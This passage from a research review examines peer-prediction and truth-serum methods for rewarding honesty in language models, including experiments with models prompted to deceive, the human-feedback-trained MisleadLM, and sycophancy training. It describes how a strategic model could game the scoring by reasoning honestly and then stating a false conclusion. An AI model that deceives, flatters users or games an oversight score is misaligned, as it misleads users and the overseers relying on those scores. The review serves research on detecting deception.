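In the theorem, this claim applies to "any agent", but the proof covers only participants, and the claim is false for experts. Experts are paid the most for accuracy when answers are easy to predict, as in the equilibrium where every blender buyer says "yes".

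Theorem 2 drops the shared prior. Participants and experts instead draw their priors at random from the same population of priors. The intuition is that a lie tailored to one listener's beliefs does not work on a large and varied crowd. Honesty is then an *ε-equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain more than ε by changing alone. The theorem states that this holds with probability 1 − δ if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

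(16(I + L) / ε) × ln((I + L) / ε + K / δ).

K is the number of possible answers. I is the most that one participant's answer can change the log probability of another's. L is the largest difference between the log probabilities that two priors assign to the same answer.

If blender buyers' priors for a good design range from 0.25 to 0.75, I is 0.56 and L is 0.69. With ε at 0.01, a quarter of what a participant loses by flipping a coin, and δ at 5%, the formula requires about 10,200 participants and as many experts. Qiu and colleagues give free text of up to about a thousand characters as an example of a set of answers. K is then so large that the requirement rises to about ten million, even if I and L stay the same.

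The true requirement may be even higher, because the proof refers to a term in the theorem's condition that grows with 1/ε², while the condition as stated grows only with 1/ε, apart from the logarithm. In the blender example, the 1/ε² term alone comes to nearly a million. The experiments used far smaller groups, often four participants and one expert. Qiu and colleagues found that detection of deception improved as they added participants or experts, which is consistent with the theorem but does not test its bound.

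Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that both of their theorems concern a participant who deceives alone, and they leave collusion to future work. Theorem 1 also compares honesty with other equilibria, but not with a coalition that lies while everyone else is honest.

In the theorems, experts receive rewards for accurate forecasts, and their honesty is part of the equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues don't train the experts on those rewards in their experiments. They instead assume that the experts are honest, and argue that weak models tend not to deceive.

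### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas, including mathematics, medicine, law and general knowledge. They turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse the effect with peer prediction. Four copies of the original Llama model answered each question, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as each participant. The researchers used its forecasts to rank the four answers, then paired the highest with the lowest. They trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs to make the higher-ranked answer more likely and the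 lower-ranked one less likely.

This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. Building the pairs from a model's direct ratings of each answer worked less well, whether the judge was SmolLM-135M or a model with 7 billion parameters.

An expert too weak to answer many of the questions therefore gave a useful training signal. But three of the four answers came from honest copies of the same model, so an answer that resembled the others was usually honest. This limits what the result shows about groups in which deception is common. The honest majority can't explain the whole result, though, because the judges ranked similar sets of answers and did worse.

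### When a weaker expert works better

In further tests, Qiu and colleagues instructed some copies of a model to be honest and others to be deceptive, then measured how well the scores distinguished them. These participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Detection generally improved as the expert became weaker relative to the participants, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

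Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. The informant adds little when the juror is capable and can work out most of the case alone. A weak juror depends on the informant, so honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more harm. This fits the theory, in which a source earns a reward only for information the expert lacks.

The pattern has many exceptions. In a comparison of individual models, when Qwen2.5-7B was the expert for honest and deceptive copies of the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the honest copy scored higher on 81% of questions. The share was only 44%, worse than chance, when Qwen2.5-3B was the expert for copies of the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

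Another test measured the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness. The participants were three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the correlations.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
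| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones, while a judge of the same size gave the best result in the table. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low figures to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no outcome. That comparison does lower a correlation, but not by this much: if scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation would be 0.80. It also can't turn a positive relationship into a negative one. The juror explanation doesn't account for the negative sign either, since a juror who learns little from the informant should produce scores near zero.

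The results also varied by subject. Qiu and colleagues averaged scores and accuracy for each model in each subject area, and found an overall correlation of 0.50 between the two. The correlation was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher accuracy tended to go with lower scores. They suggest that models may hold more similar priors in scientific subjects, but they didn't test this.

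They recommend choosing an expert by trying several models on a small set of questions with known answers. An organiser needs this step because the wrong expert can reverse the ranking. But it reintroduces the need for some ground truth, and the best expert on checkable questions may not be the best on questions nobody can check.

### When deceivers are the majority

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but when two or three copies deceived, the deceivers scored higher. Honesty likewise loses its advantage in the blender example once half of the buyers swap "yes" and "no".

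SmolLM-360M did better as the expert. Qiu and colleagues calculated what each copy would have scored if it alone had switched between honesty and deception. Honesty led to higher scores overall, even when three of the four copies deceived. In that case, comparing the honest copy's score directly with the deceivers' scores gave mixed results.

One possible reason is that the deceivers had no common plan. If each invents its own falsehood, the effect is closer to random answers, which undermine honesty less than swapped ones. Three models that agreed on the same false answer would be a harder test.

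Even with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, peer prediction could reward similarity instead of honesty if the honest answers were more alike. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested three honest and three deceptive models from different developers and again found that weaker experts did better. Models from different developers are less likely to share a writing style that identifies the honest group, though they may still share mistakes.

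### Lying on instruction

Most of the deceivers lied because they were prompted to give false but convincing answers. Qiu and colleagues then used another prompt to remove any caveats or admissions that the answer was false. These models didn't know how the scores worked and gained nothing from a higher score. Their lies test whether the rule detects falsehoods, whereas the theorems concern whether a respondent who wants a high score can gain by lying.

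A strategic liar would look for false answers that still help the expert, and the word-for-word scoring allows this. Answers typically ran to 300 to 1,000 words, most of them reasoning, so the reasoning accounts for most of the score. A model could reason honestly, which would help the expert predict another model's reasoning, then state a false conclusion in its last line and probably keep most of its score.

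Models already produce answers of this kind for other reasons. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to adapt their answers to what the user seems to believe. They found that a model's reasoning often led to one conclusion while its final line gave the opposite.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with MisleadLM, a model that other researchers had trained on human feedback and that had learned to mislead people without being told to. Smaller experts again distinguished it from honest models better than larger ones did. This is better evidence than the prompted lies because MisleadLM learned to deceive in response to an incentive. But that incentive was to win human approval, and the model had no chance to adapt to an expert's forecasts.

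Every model in these experiments dates from 2024 or earlier. More capable models might find strategies that these did not, so the success of small experts against the tested models is weak evidence about deliberate manipulation by newer ones.

### Labels that predict one another

A model can also supply its own training labels if they fit together well enough. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask a model to label many claims as true or false, or to say which of two answers is better. They measure the *mutual predictability* of the labels by hiding each one in turn and asking how probable the model finds it, given the others:

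Σ ln P(label i | question i, all other labels).

The total is high when the labels appear to follow one rule that the model has learned. Unlike peer prediction, this method compares one model's labels on different questions, and no respondent chooses a strategy to raise its pay.

The measure has the familiar weakness that if every label is "true", each is easy to predict from the rest. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same mathematical problem as correct, or labelling answer A better than B and B better than A. A search procedure starts from a few random labels, then adds and revises labels to raise the combined score.

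The penalty can also rule out some reversed labels. If two different answers to the same question are both wrong, swapping "true" and "false" would mark both as correct, which is a contradiction. Comparisons lack this protection, because always preferring the worse answer, or the longer one, is as consistent as always preferring the better one. For comparisons, the method depends on the meaning of "better" the model has already learned.

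Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones in tests of mathematics and common misconceptions. In a comparison of chatbot answers, it worked better than training on labels from paid workers. The method was 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators.

Wen and colleagues then designed a task to make the method fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The method did no better than guessing, because many other rules fit the word "better" more naturally. A coherent set of labels may follow a different rule from the one the organiser has in mind, as can happen when peer graders rely on a low-effort signal.

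They also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, and a second model trained on those labels then rated the assistant's answers during its training. On average, the assistant performed about as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher for chat and safety and lower for mathematics and coding. This shows that mutual predictability can draw out knowledge a model already has. It does not address the case of a model that deliberately gives false labels, since such a model could make its false labels coherent too.

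### Trying the serum on language models

The serum needs predictions as well as answers, and language models may not predict one another well. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items and combined their votes in several ways. All the variants of the serum, and the "surprisingly popular" method, were less accurate than a plain majority vote. The gap was only about one percentage point, or nine items, but statistically significant. A test with 150 questions from other subjects showed the same pattern.

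Liu gives three reasons. The models learned from much of the same data, so their mistakes are related in ways the theory excludes. They don't act strategically. And their stated confidence is generated text, which need not match any consistent set of beliefs.

With a panel of four, a small error in the predictions can also change the result. If three models vote "yes" and the average prediction for "yes" is 80%, the actual share of 75% is lower than predicted, so the surprisingly popular method returns "no". If the average prediction were 70%, the method would return "yes", the majority's answer.

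The serum's variants reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 21% to 32%. Liu used the serum to combine votes, not to reward the models, so these results don't test it as an incentive.

Mytsyk and colleagues did use the serum as a reward. They gave SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, true/false questions along with a user's opinion. For each question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". They used the serum to score the responses against one another and trained the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

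On 100 test questions, training with the serum reduced the share of answers that changed when the user expressed an opinion from 23% to 4%. Accuracy in the presence of the opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Rewarding correct answers instead reduced the share to 5% and raised accuracy by 17 points rather than 13. The serum therefore did nearly as well as rewarding correct answers, but without needing to know them. A simpler method, which trains directly on correct answers with made-up user opinions attached, reduced the share to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation.

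The user's opinion works like a cheap signal, because all 64 responses can follow it without considering the question. The serum removes the benefit only once the predictions take this into account. Suppose 40% of honest responses would be "true", but 30% of all responses copy a user who says "true". The share of "true" then rises to

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58.

If the responses still predict 40%, "true" is surprisingly common and scores ln(0.58/0.40) = 0.37, so the serum rewards flattery. If they all predict 58%, "true" scores zero. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore expected sycophancy to rise before it fell. It followed that pattern in four of five training runs with variants of this reward, but with only one run per variant, they couldn't rule out chance.

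Three of four other models showed no significant improvement on the same true/false test. The fourth, Phi-3, improved significantly under one of two prompts, but only after Mytsyk and colleagues used the correct answers to select a version from before its training collapsed. In longer conversations, all five models held their position for more turns under pressure, and the increase was significant for three.

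### Does training reach the equilibrium?

An equilibrium proof does not show that training will lead a model to the equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of ranked answers, so the deceptive model never played against other adapting models, and the expert never changed. Their experiment shows that high-scoring answers can be good examples to imitate, which is useful even if no equilibrium exists.

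*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting closer to the repeated game. One model answers questions, and three others judge whether each answer is correct. Kong's determinant rule sets the judges' rewards. The judges then adjust the probabilities of their verdicts, while the underlying models stay unchanged, and a majority vote decides which answer to accept.

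On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the vote was right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the best of the three judges alone. On GPQA, a harder science test, the method scored 23%, compared with 18% for the best competing method. Both scores are below the 25% that guessing would average, since each GPQA question has four options.

Chen and colleagues prove that the judges' behaviour converges to a unique truthful equilibrium, assuming that the judges start near honest behaviour and stay there, and that the payments have a convenient shape in that region. The equilibrium isn't unique over the full range of strategies, because the determinant rule pays just as much when every judge swaps "correct" and "incorrect". The theorem therefore shows that honesty can be stable, but not that training would lead a deceptive model to it.

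The theory also assumes that judges' mistakes are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by running the models separately. This prevents the models from copying one another, but two models that learned the same misconception will still make the same mistake.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, with a large enough group and accurate predictions, an honest response receives a higher average reward than a sycophantic one, but they say they do not prove that training reduces sycophancy. Reversing every answer also receives the same reward as telling the truth. They expect the model to stay on the honest side during training because it starts there and any mixture of honest and reversed answers receives a lower reward than either alone.

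Training can also stop in a state that the theorem doesn't favour. If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with certainty, they all score zero. Training uses only the differences between scores, so the model then stops changing. Two runs collapsed to a single answer, one with Phi-3 and one in which Mytsyk and colleagues had removed the reward for predictions. In the second run, the sycophancy measure improved under one of the two prompts, because a model that always gives the same answer never changes it to suit the user, but accuracy fell to about 50%.

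A comparison of several rewards gives further reason to doubt that the equilibrium caused the improvement. For a group of 64 responses, the robust serum of Witkowski and Parkes has a stronger guarantee than Prelec's serum, but training with it did not significantly reduce sycophancy, and in one test the share of changed answers rose by 11 percentage points. The peer truth serum has the weakest guarantee of the three, but training with it reduced the share by 15 points.

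Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the two successful rules work because both give larger rewards for rarer answers. That doesn't explain why rewarding only the predictions, and not the answers, reduced the share by 14 points. They suggest that the model may have responded to the prompt, which told it that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward, or that responses with the majority answer tended to include better predictions. They tested neither explanation.
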